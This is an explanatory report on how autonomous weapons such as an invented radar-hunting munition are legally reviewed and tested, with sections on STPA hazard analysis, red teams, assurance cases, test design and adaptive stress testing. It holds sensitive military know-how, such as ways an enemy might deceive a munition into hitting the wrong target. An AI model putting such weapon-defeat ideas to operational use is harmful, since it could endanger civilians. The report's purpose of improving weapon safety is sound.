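The legal review on the officials' list resembles one required by treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new and modified weapons.

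Among other things, the lawyers have to determine whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. With a rifle, they can learn most of this from the design, because a soldier chooses what to shoot at. The Tern selects its own targets, so the lawyers need to know what it will dive on, what else it might mistake for a radar, and how often and in which surroundings it will make that mistake. Most of these facts can only come from tests.

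The phrase "some or all circumstances" also allows a conditional answer. Lawyers might find the Tern lawful in an empty desert but not in a box with a motorway through it. They can sensibly make that distinction only if the testers have tried both kinds of place, or at least enough different traffic to estimate the risk in each. The preliminary review comes too early for this, because the lawyers are still judging a design and a test plan. They are most useful at that stage if they tell the testers which facts they will need later.

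Tests of target recognition cannot establish some legally important facts. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Testers can measure how well a weapon recognises a bus, but they cannot determine from this who will be on board when the weapon strikes. The ICRC also doubts that forces could use autonomous weapons against people in any realistic combat situation without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. A test of whether a weapon can recognise surrender would have to cover the many ways people surrender, including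 ones that no test designer has thought of.

It is also not always clear what the lawyers should review. In September 2026, a group of government experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The group's earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the difference could be important. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the data, but the two could be said to operate together. Sari suggests that sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack could then need Article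 36 reviews, although it is unclear whether the experts intended this. The group's chair said that the new wording meant essentially the same as the old.

The harder part of Sari's argument for testers concerns networks in which the sensor that finds a target, the software that checks it and the weapon that strikes it can all change between attacks. Ten sensors, five analysis programs and eight weapons can form 400 different chains. A lawyer with test results for three of them would have to guess about the rest. The Hornet shootdown suggests that guessing would be risky, because it took both a false radar track and an interceptor with its own seeker to bring down that jet.

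### The overdue revision and the defence bill

President Trump's June memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. Three months after that deadline, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it, and it is unclear whether the testing rules will change.

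The memorandum's wider purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, and according to DefenseScoop it reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. Senator Gallego objects partly because of the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warns in his letter that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident on an ally's territory, hoping the ally would then restrict American bases or overflights. If he is right, testers need to try deceptions that could make the weapon hit the wrong target, as well as the decoys and netting that make it miss.

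Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the previous update as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have strong reasons to want weapons that work, but the Patriot's record shows that an army can learn of a fault from its own tests and exercises and still go to war without fixing it.

The directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select targets without an operator. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is wrong if it means that a person must select each target.

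The defence act for 2024 already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate's new annual defence bill would go further. NOTUS reported in June that it would write some of the directive's testing protocols for fully autonomous weapons into law, and would require the department to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill had not then reached the Senate floor.

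Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the bill's AI provisions, argues that the law is not keeping up with the technology. Putting the testing rules into law would also stop a future defence secretary from dropping them by reissuing a directive. The main difficulty, raised by Senator Mike Rounds, is that any AI policy may be outdated within six months, and a statute is harder to amend than a directive. This is a better argument against writing particular test methods into law than against requiring tests and having someone outside the Pentagon see the results.

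Incident reports would be useful however the technology changes. Much of what is publicly known about the drone-boat accidents off California comes from unnamed sources, a leaked video and a book. Regular reports would let Congress compare a weapon's failures in service with what its tests had predicted. But a detailed account of a weapon's weaknesses would also help an enemy, so many of the reports would probably have to be secret.

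The Pentagon is building a new organisation to buy and use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 and is seeking its own acquisition powers. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command, to test weapons and submit them for review. If the new command develops weapons itself, a revised directive will need to give it the same duty explicitly.

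### Rules in Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to all of the ministry's AI, from maintenance software to weapons, and require its major organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Project teams must plan for verification and validation throughout a system's life. Rules this broad can hardly set one acceptable failure rate, and much therefore depends on the performance targets each project chooses. Britain is also bound by Article 36, unlike the United States.

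In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI, and the one on reliability is nearly identical to the Pentagon's. Both call for "explicit, well-defined" uses, with testing and assurance within those uses throughout a system's life cycle. NATO's version adds that this can include NATO or national certification procedures. Taken seriously, the principle is demanding, because trials for one use would provide no assurance for another.

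The UN experts came closest to agreeing on international testing rules. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft of their report called for testing "in realistic and variable operational environments". It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". That standard leaves about as much to judgement as the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence".

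The delegates also argued over simulation. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic" to a clause on simulations because realistic ones help give confidence in a weapon. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots urged caution about relying on "realistic simulations" at all. Both concerns are reasonable. A simulation can cover far more situations than a test range, but validating it takes real trials.

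The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus with reservations, recorded in another United Nations transcript. Turkey read the paragraph on legal reviews to mean that each state would conduct them according to its own existing obligations, and said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Under that reading, a state could announce that its weapon had passed every test, and other states would have few ways to check.

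The convention's review conference then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. It ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The news agency AFP described the outcome more hopefully, reporting in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that countries had agreed on 21 November to open a path towards an international agreement. The conference produced no binding rule on how states must test autonomous weapons.

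## How do experts work out in advance how a weapon could fail?

A trial can reveal a failure only if testers create the conditions for it. If they run a drone boat only in open water, they won't learn what it does under tow. So before the trials, armed forces ask people who know the weapon, its users and its likely enemies to work out how it could fail. A structured study of this kind is called a *hazard analysis*. It mainly produces a list of failures worth testing for, including some that have not yet happened in any weapon. Computers can also search simulations for failures, but people still have to decide what the simulations include.

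Some failures that experts look for involve no broken part. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a group of US Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. As part of a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Anyone who knew both the test plan and the substitution rule could have identified the danger by analysis alone.

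### Lists of parts and trees of causes

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can break and trace what each breakage would do to the rest of the weapon. For the Tern, the invented radar-hunting munition, one entry might be that the camera's heater fails, the lens ices over and the Tern finds no targets. FMEA is good for finding weak components, but it usually considers one failure at a time, and many of the failures it finds don't endanger bystanders. Slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, associate FMEA with faults that make a system unreliable without making it unsafe.

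A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works backwards. Suppose that a later model of the Tern sends video to an operator, who can call off an attack. For the Tern to hit a civilian truck, its classifier must mistake the truck for a radar and the operator must fail to step in. If the classifier makes this mistake with one truck in a thousand, and the operator misses one mistake in ten, the tree gives

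0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one truck in 10,000. But the multiplication is valid only if the two errors are independent. Suppose that the classifier makes all its mistakes in the tenth of passes when the sun is low, when it gets one truck in a hundred wrong. Glare on the video also makes the operator miss half of the mistakes at those times. The risk is then

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005

which is five times as high, although the classifier's average error rate has not changed. The operator's average need not have changed either, if the operator does better in good light.

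A fault tree will omit the sun as a possible cause of failure if the analyst doesn't think of it. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, criticize fault trees for giving no help in deciding which causes to include, so that the result depends entirely on the analyst's experience and insight.

### Working through STPA

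*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives analysts more guidance. It treats accidents as failures of control, in which people or software give the wrong commands or the right commands have no effect, whether or not anything breaks.

The later Tern's software must abort an attack when a civilian vehicle comes within 50 metres of the target, and the operator can order an abort by radio. After aborting, the Tern climbs and circles until the area is clear.

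**Step 1: define the losses.** The analysts begin with the outcomes that the weapon's users, buyers or anyone else with a stake in it would find unacceptable. Here these are harm to civilians, harm to friendly troops and failure of the mission. They then identify the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings:

- H1: the Tern dives while a civilian vehicle is within 50 metres of the target;
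- H2: the Tern comes down away from its target with its warhead armed;
- H3: the Tern leaves a radar alone although no civilian vehicle is near it.

Leveson and Thomas advise against using words such as "unsafe" and "unintended" to define a hazard, because they do not specify what to prevent. By that standard, "unintended engagement", the central term in the Pentagon's directive, would be a poor definition. A definition that gives a distance, such as fifty metres, is more useful because engineers can measure it.

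**The second step is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what. The battery commander is at the top and gives the operator a search area and rules. The operator can send the Tern's software a launch or abort command, and the software controls the engine, fins and warhead. Commands go down the diagram, and feedback such as video and battery level goes up. Each controller, human or software, also has a *process model*, a representation of what is happening that may be wrong. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a fault. In this example, the Tern doesn't send the operator confirmation that an abort command has arrived.

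**Step 3: list the unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. The analysts go through them for every command in the diagram and specify the circumstances that make each one dangerous. For the software's abort command, the list might include these:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not abort when a car is 30 metres from the target | H1 |
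| Given | The software aborts when the battery is too low for another circuit | H2, H3 |
| Given too early or too late | The software aborts when the Tern is too low to pull out of its dive | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The software ends the abort while the car is still there | H1 |

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but nobody can prove that the analysts have thought of every situation in which, for example, a late abort would be dangerous. The analysts must keep an entry on the list even when a safeguard exists. The software's failure to abort stays on the list even though the operator could step in, because the operator might be looking at something else.

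**Step 4: find the causes.** The analysts now ask why a controller would give each unsafe command, and why a safe command might have no effect. Newcomers can get stuck here, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure partly to help them. A list of single causes, such as "camera fault", is not enough, because it can hide the way several causes combine. Three scenarios for the Tern might be:

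1. A car approaches the radar and the software aborts. The car then stops under a tree, where the camera loses it. The software forgets any vehicle it has not seen for three seconds, so it concludes that the area is clear and dives again.
2. The operator sees a car that the software has missed and presses the abort button. The screen immediately shows "aborted", although jamming has blocked the signal. The operator turns to another Tern while the first one continues its attack.
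3. A car appears in the thirty-ninth minute of the flight and the software aborts. The battery cannot carry the Tern round again, so it comes down on a road. Its warhead is still armed, because the Tern disarms itself only after forty minutes.

An FMEA could easily miss all three, because no component breaks in any of them. Each scenario can be turned into a test with a dummy warhead:

1. Testers drive a remote-controlled car to within 30 metres of a mock radar and hide it under a net for two, five or thirty seconds. They repeat this at several points in the Tern's approach. The Tern passes if it stays away until its camera has seen the car leave or the operator has confirmed that the area is clear.
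2. Trained operators manage four simulated Terns at once, and testers block one abort command without warning. The system passes if the screen shows that the Tern has not confirmed the command and the operator notices in time to do something about it.
3. Testers trigger aborts after 35, 38 and 39 minutes, using worn batteries, and record the state of the fuze. The Tern passes if the fuze is safe every time before the Tern reaches the ground.

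### What STPA found before a real flight test

In July 2023 the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron first flew a large unmanned aircraft, the XQ-58A, under the control of neural networks. Engineers had trained the networks in simulation, and the aircraft came from a separate programme. The aircraft capped the size of the networks' commands and switched the networks off if it flew too fast, flew too low or broke certain other limits. A remote pilot could also switch them off at any time.

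In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe how a team applied STPA after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight. The three sessions took eleven days, including training. The team assumed that the networks "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards would be enough, rather than trying to predict what the networks would do.

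Some of these safeguards had flaws. The limiters checked each command separately, so they could let through a dangerous combination of commands that were individually within limits. They also did not account for earlier commands, so they could not stop the networks from rocking the aircraft harder and harder. The crew could not easily change the speeds and heights at which the automatic switch-off took effect, so they could not test it without taking the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the networks were not always flying when it was. According to MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, even the scripted manoeuvre for handing control safely back to the pilot introduced new risks.

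The Department of Defense says this analysis found 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. That is good evidence that the earlier reviews had missed a lot, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because a fresh team with eleven more days might have found many of the same problems using another method. The analysis also came late, after the aircraft's design was fixed, and some of the remedies were what Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids".

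Leveson and Thomas go much further. They write that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at a lower cost. But they helped to develop STPA, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on it. Their most persuasive evidence is that in some cases, though they do not say how many, analysts who did not know that an accident had happened found its cause only with STPA. Studies of known accidents are weaker evidence, because an analyst who already knows how an accident happened can hardly show that the method would have picked out that scenario beforehand. One such study is an MIT thesis, *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013), which applied the theory behind STPA to the Patriot's shootdown of the Tornado.

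The quality of the analysts may matter as much as the method. The Department of Defense warns that STPA results can vary widely with the participants' expertise. A weapon programme could measure this by having two groups analyse the same weapon separately. Suppose that one group finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The second group has found 15 of the first group's 40, or 37.5 per cent. If it found the same share of all the hazards, the total is about

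30 ÷ 0.375 = 80

Together the groups have found 55, so about 25 are still missing. This estimate assumes that the groups overlook things independently. If both took the same courses and worked on the same earlier missile, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

### How likely is each failure?

STPA does not produce probabilities, but a programme with 55 hazards and money for 20 trials may want them. It can ask experts to estimate them, preferably by answering narrow questions, such as how many of 1,000 abort commands would fail to reach the Tern under jamming of a given strength. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, answering alone at first so that the most senior person does not influence the others. The experts then compare their reasons and may revise their figures.

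Suppose three experts put the chance of a lost command at 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent. The ordinary average is about 2 per cent. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest figure, is about 0.8 per cent. It would be better to find out why the experts disagree before choosing between the two averages. The one who said 5 per cent may be imagining a jammer right next to the radar, in which case the experts are answering different questions.

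The organisers can check the experts by adding questions whose answers the organisers already know, such as how often the radio failed on an earlier munition. If an expert gives 90 per cent ranges for ten such quantities, about nine of the ranges should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges were that accurate would get five or fewer right only about once in 600 tries, so an expert with that score is almost certainly overconfident. But the known answers mostly concern fairly common events, and an expert who estimates those well may still estimate rare ones badly.

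Leveson and Thomas are sceptical of such estimates, citing psychological research which found that people judge the odds of unusual events very badly. Their example is an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. At the manufacturer's rate, about 60,000 aircraft would have had to fly day and night to produce two such events in a fortnight, on average. Leveson and Thomas also report that engineers on real projects often dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely when there were plausible ways for them to occur. It therefore seems reasonable to use experts' estimates to decide which tests to run first, but risky to use them to justify skipping a cheap test.

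### Red teams

A *red team* tries to make the weapon fail on purpose. Its members play the enemy and can also play the weapon's own users making mistakes. The Department of Defense recommends testing the weapon against simulated adversaries during development and having red teams continue to attack it after it enters service.

Engineers and soldiers tend to notice different things. An engineer on the Tern's red team might look for a radio signal that imitates an abort command. A soldier might suggest parking a civilian car beside every radar. The abort rule, which exists to protect civilians, would then protect the radars and give the enemy a reason to keep civilians close to them. A soldier might also predict that, after a few such failures, the Tern's own crews would look for a way to switch the rule off. The team could check this by running an exercise in which the rule repeatedly makes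 crews miss targets and watching what they try.

The Department of Defense notes that a red team's assumptions about an adversary's behaviour may not match the real threat. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because the team had the wrong equipment or too little time.

### Assurance cases

By this stage a programme may have hundreds of hazards, test results and expert opinions. An *assurance case* organises them into an argument that the weapon is acceptable for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. It should also record possible *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

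A recent American test shows how a defeater works. Missiles on test ranges carry a system that destroys them if they stray. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, describe a version that makes this decision by itself, using satellite navigation and boundaries that engineers load before the flight. On 13 September 2025, testers flew it on a crewed NASA aircraft, which crossed the boundaries deliberately. The test cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods. A short assurance argument based on the flight might be:

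- **Claim:** the system will stop a missile that leaves its permitted area.
- **Evidence:** it correctly issued termination commands after the aircraft crossed the boundaries, and also when testers simulated a loss of the navigation signal.
- **Argument:** the system received the same kinds of data on the aircraft as it would on a missile, so it will behave in the same way there.

The defeater is that the test used an aircraft instead of a missile. A missile launch may shake the electronics much harder, and a missile's higher speed leaves less room for delay. If the system takes half a second to react, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second travels 100 metres past the boundary, while a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second travels 500 metres. The testers also could not destroy an aircraft with people in it, so the flight could not show that a command would bring a missile down.

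The flight still supports the narrower claim that the software recognises a boundary and sends the right command at the speeds tested. To support the original claim, engineers would need more evidence, such as results from vibration tests and from firing a real missile. Agte and colleagues acknowledge that the system was not mounted as it would be in a missile, and they present the flight mainly as a cheap way to develop the technology before a missile programme depends on it.

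### Why the experts may still miss something

Experts from the same field often have the same blind spots. STPA helps by making them consider every command, but they also draw the diagram, and they will not examine anything they leave off it. For example, a diagram of the drone boat that capsized its towboat off California would have been little use if it had left out the towboat. Bowers and Thomas recommend including operators and the test team as well as specialists in the system, which should help, but not with an enemy tactic that is new to all of them.

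Confirmation bias is a particular danger in assurance cases, because the people who write them start with the conclusion they hope to support. The bias gets worse late in a project. Leveson writes that when engineers find design flaws too late to fix them, the effort turns to arguing that the flaws "do not need to be fixed". Starting early removes some of this pressure. A programme can also assign the search for defeaters (reasons the case could be wrong) to people who gain nothing if the weapon is approved.

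Secrecy limits who can help predict failures. Analysts without security clearance may not know how strong the enemy's jammers are or what its decoys look like, but a panel of only cleared analysts will be smaller and probably less varied. It can help to divide the work. For example, an analyst without clearance can propose a scenario in which the radio link fails just as the operator orders an abort, and cleared testers can then add the enemy's actual jamming power.

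The people who know a weapon best usually work for its developer, which has an interest in a favourable result, as AI companies do when they assess their own models. The US Missile Defense Agency tried to address this by commissioning a "non-advocate" assessment of its missile defences, using a method based on STPA. Independence meant that the analysts had to learn the system from existing documents and made their recommendations late, when the design was harder to change. The assessment was still not entirely independent, since Pereira was the agency's own safety officer for the system and Lee and Howard worked for a contractor.

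Pereira and colleagues explain the method with a fictional interceptor. Its operators can turn off every rule for discarding old radar tracks, so the system may keep registering a target when the sky is empty. One mistaken "weapons free" command would then make a launcher accept firing instructions. The analysts understood this only after interviewing the developers, because the specification did not clearly define an active track. They say the real assessment gave managers a sound basis for accepting risks, but they do not list the faults they found in the real system, so outsiders cannot judge how well the method worked.

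## How do testers choose conditions and search simulations for failures?

Testers use a hazard analysis to decide which failures to look for. They still have to choose the weather, terrain, traffic and enemy behaviour to test, and they can't test every combination. The Department of Defense warns that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of them.

Even a short list gets out of hand. Suppose the Tern's testers consider only 12 factors, among them the height of the sun, the wind, the ground cover, the netting and the traffic, and allow four settings for each. The number of combinations is

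4¹² = 16,777,216

At ten flights a day, testing every combination of the twelve factors would take about 4,600 years. Simulation helps, but not enough, because some autonomy software can't run faster than real time. A simulated forty-minute mission may therefore take forty minutes, and at that speed a thousand computers would need about fifteen months to run every combination. Adding a thirteenth factor with four settings would increase that to five years.

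Testers therefore sample the operating envelope and try to get good coverage from few tests. The number of flights is a poor measure of coverage, because a hundred flights over the same desert at noon test only one set of conditions. "Code coverage" is a different measure, the share of a program's source code that runs during a test. Testers could run every line of the Tern's code without ever showing its camera a snowy field.

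### Covering every pair of conditions

If a failure depends on only one or two factors, testers can look for it by covering every pair of settings at least once, instead of all 16.8 million combinations. Twelve factors form 66 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, so there are 1,056 paired settings to cover. Each flight covers 66 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen flights are enough.

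One way to choose them starts from a standard table with 16 rows and five columns, filled with the numbers 1 to 4, in which any two columns contain all 16 possible pairs of numbers. Each row describes a flight, and each column gives the settings of one factor. The table can handle five factors by itself. To handle twelve, testers use it twice:

1. They give each factor its own two-digit code, using only the digits 1 to 5. Wind might be 11, sun 12 and netting 21.
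2. In the first 16 flights, each factor takes its settings from the column that matches its first digit.
3. In the next 16 flights, it takes them from the column that matches its second digit.

Any two codes differ in at least one digit. Wind and sun share column 1 in the first half of the programme, but they use columns 1 and 2 in the second half, so those flights cover all 16 pairs of wind and sun settings. The whole programme takes 32 flights.

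Three factors with four settings each have 64 combinations, and 32 flights can include at most half of them. Imagine that the Tern mistakes a truck for a radar only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the truck is carrying a ladder. The 32 flights will include each pair of these conditions but may never include all three together, in which case every flight passes. Covering every set of three settings takes at least 64 flights, and more with twelve factors. Even then, a fault that occurs only some of the time may not show up on the one flight that could have revealed it.

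The design also covers only the factors and values that testers list. If the four sun heights are 10, 30, 50 and 70 degrees, no flight will reveal a fault that appears only at 3 degrees. If testers don't list snow, the table won't include any flights planned for snow.

Covering pairs is good for finding failures but crude for measuring how much each condition matters. To measure these effects, testers use a *designed experiment*, varying several factors in a pattern that lets them separate the effect of each. Say the Tern finds 90 per cent of bare radars under a high sun, 85 per cent of bare radars under a low sun, and 75 per cent of netted radars under a high sun. A tester who changed one factor at a time would stop there and expect about 70 per cent for netted radars under a low sun. The true figure might be 20 per cent, because the net's shadows break up the radar's outline. Testers can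 see this *interaction* only if they try both changes together.

The order of the flights matters too. If the crew flies against all the netted targets at dawn because the nets are already up, testers can't separate the effect of the nets from that of the light. Testers normally randomise the order to avoid this, although they can't randomise the weather. Pentagon regulations require programmes to use scientific test design of this kind.

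### Letting each result choose the next test

In *sequential testing*, testers use the results of each batch of flights to choose the next batch, which they can't do with a fixed list. Suppose the nineteenth flight ends with a mistaken dive. The flight had a setting for each of the 12 factors, so the cause could be any one of those settings, any of 66 pairs or any of 220 sets of three. The testers can repeat the flight 12 times, changing a different factor each time. If the fault is repeatable and disappears only when they change the sun, the road or the truck's load, then those three settings together caused it.

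The Department of Defense recommends a similar cycle on a larger scale. Testers run many cheap, rough simulations and discard the conditions in which the weapon almost always succeeds or almost always fails, because further tests there would add little. They then run expensive, accurate tests on the remaining conditions. If the results differ from those of the rough simulations, the rough models are usually wrong, so the testers repair them and run the batch again. The department advises testing single components, such as a camera and its target detector, before testing the whole weapon.

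Software can choose many of the test conditions. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which searches for *performance boundaries*, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. If the Tern nearly always finds a radar that is one third covered by netting and nearly always misses one that is two thirds covered, testers learn the most from a trial with the radar half covered. A slightly inaccurate simulator is also most likely to give the wrong result there.

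The search works as follows:

1. Testers specify what can vary, such as the positions of obstacles, and how to score the result.
2. The tool simulates some scenarios and fits a statistical model to the scores. The model estimates the score of any untried scenario and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. The tool picks new scenarios where the score seems to change steeply and the estimate is still uncertain, simulates them and refits the model. It repeats this many times.
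4. It groups the results by outcome and selects neighbouring scenarios that ended differently. Testers can use these to plan live trials.

Mullins and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated undersea vehicle, which had to reach a point on the far side of a two-kilometre area and return before its battery ran out. The tool moved three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, and recorded whether the vehicle reached the point and whether it got back. They deliberately gave the vehicle naive navigation so that there would be failures to find.

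In tests on mathematical functions with known boundaries, the tool found nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the samples that an evenly spread design needed. But going from two variables to three greatly increased the number of samples required, so a problem with 12 would be much harder. According to *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, naval test facilities used the tool to identify conditions that cause faults in the safety behaviour of undersea vehicles.

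### Searching for the likeliest failure

Boundary search treats a scenario as a set of conditions fixed at the start, but many failures develop over time, as when a truck turns, a cloud passes and the Tern's camera loses the radar at a critical moment. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. It treats the search as a game between a learning program and the weapon. At each time step, the program chooses a *disturbance*, such as a gust of wind or a movement by another vehicle, and learns from a reward.

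Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward in three parts:

- at every step before the end, log *p*(*x* | *s*), where *p* is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of disturbance *x* in situation *s*;
- if the simulation ends in a failure, a fixed reward *R*;
- if it ends without a failure, −*d*, where *d* measures how far the weapon was from failing.

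Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program earns most by causing a failure through the likeliest chain of events. Take two ways to make the Tern dive on a truck. One needs a freak gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The other needs three flashes of glare, each independent of the others and with a probability of 1 in 10. Leaving aside the ordinary moments in between, the rewards before the final *R* are

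ln(0.0001) ≈ −9.2

3 × ln(0.1) ≈ −6.9

The program chooses the glare over the gust because the glare is ten times as likely. The penalty *d* guides the search before the program has found any failure. For the Tern, *d* could be the gap between the highest score any truck received and 0.70, the score at which the Tern dives. The program would then rank a flight in which a truck scored 0.65 as more promising than one in which no truck scored above 0.20. *R* has to be large, or the program might choose a probable near miss over an improbable failure.

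Lee and colleagues use a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the disturbances it has tried as a branching tree. It repeats four steps:

1. It starts a new simulation and follows the tree, mostly choosing disturbances that have led to high rewards but sometimes ones it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches the end of the known branches, it adds a new one.
3. It finishes the simulation with random disturbances.
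4. It adds up the rewards and updates its estimate for every branch it used.

At the end, the search returns the simulation with the highest total reward, which testers can replay. The method only needs to control the simulator's random numbers and receive the probability of each step, the distance from failure and whether a failure occurred. Testers can therefore use it even if the supplier won't let them see the weapon's code.

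Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no failures when given the same computing time as the search.

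Some of the failures were useful to know about. In one, the system told all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it. Other failures depended on pilots doing things real pilots rarely do, such as suddenly diving at a passing aircraft. The simulator also left out ACAS X's early warnings to pilots, so these cases were even rarer than the simulator's probabilities implied.

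The same method can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They kept the ten best results from each search and found 28 such cases, which came from ten of the encounters. When they searched for cases in which only TCAS failed, they found 39 from 22 encounters. A weapon programme could use the method after each software update to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

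Researchers have since improved the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026), Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues use partial simulations to look for failures in a self-driving car controlled by a neural network. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried. The US Navy helped to fund the work.

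These methods are harder to apply to weapons than to airliners because an enemy chooses what to do, so its actions don't have fixed probabilities as gusts of wind do. A certain pattern of netting might appear on one radar in a thousand by chance, but if the enemy learned that it worked, it would be on every radar within weeks. A search that rewards probable events would tend to miss that pattern. For enemy actions, it makes more sense to limit the search program to what the enemy could afford and physically do, then let the program choose freely within those limits.

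### From simulated flights to real ones

The results of a search depend on how accurate the simulator is, so testers move in stages towards the real weapon. They begin with *software in the loop*, in which the weapon's actual software runs on ordinary computers in a simulated world. Next, they use *hardware in the loop*, in which the weapon's own computer, and perhaps its sensors and controls, receive simulated signals. They finish with live trials. Testers can also mix the stages, for instance by flying a real drone over an empty range while a computer feeds it simulated enemy vehicles.

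Each stage of testing can reveal faults that the one before it could not. The Tern's software might take 0.05 seconds to classify a vehicle on a developer's desktop but 0.4 seconds on the small processor in the Tern. In a dive at 60 metres per second, the Tern would travel 21 metres during the extra delay, which could decide whether it aborts in time. A bench test of the real processor would expose this without a flight. A live trial would be needed to show that vibration blurs the camera's images, unless someone had thought to simulate the vibration.

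To *validate* the simulator, testers run the same scenario in simulation and in a live trial and compare the results. The Department of Defense advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose that netted radars receive an average score of 0.80 both in simulation and in flight, but the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 0.03 in simulation and 0.10 in flight. If the scores follow a bell curve, then with a threshold of 0.70 the Tern misses about one radar in 2,300 in simulation and one in six in flight.

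The comparison is most convincing if the engineers record their predictions before the flight. If they adjust the simulator until it matches ten flights, its agreement with those ten proves little, and they need new flights to check it. Agreement is also evidence only for conditions close to those they compared, so a simulator that reproduces flights over dry sand may still be wrong about flights over wet forest.

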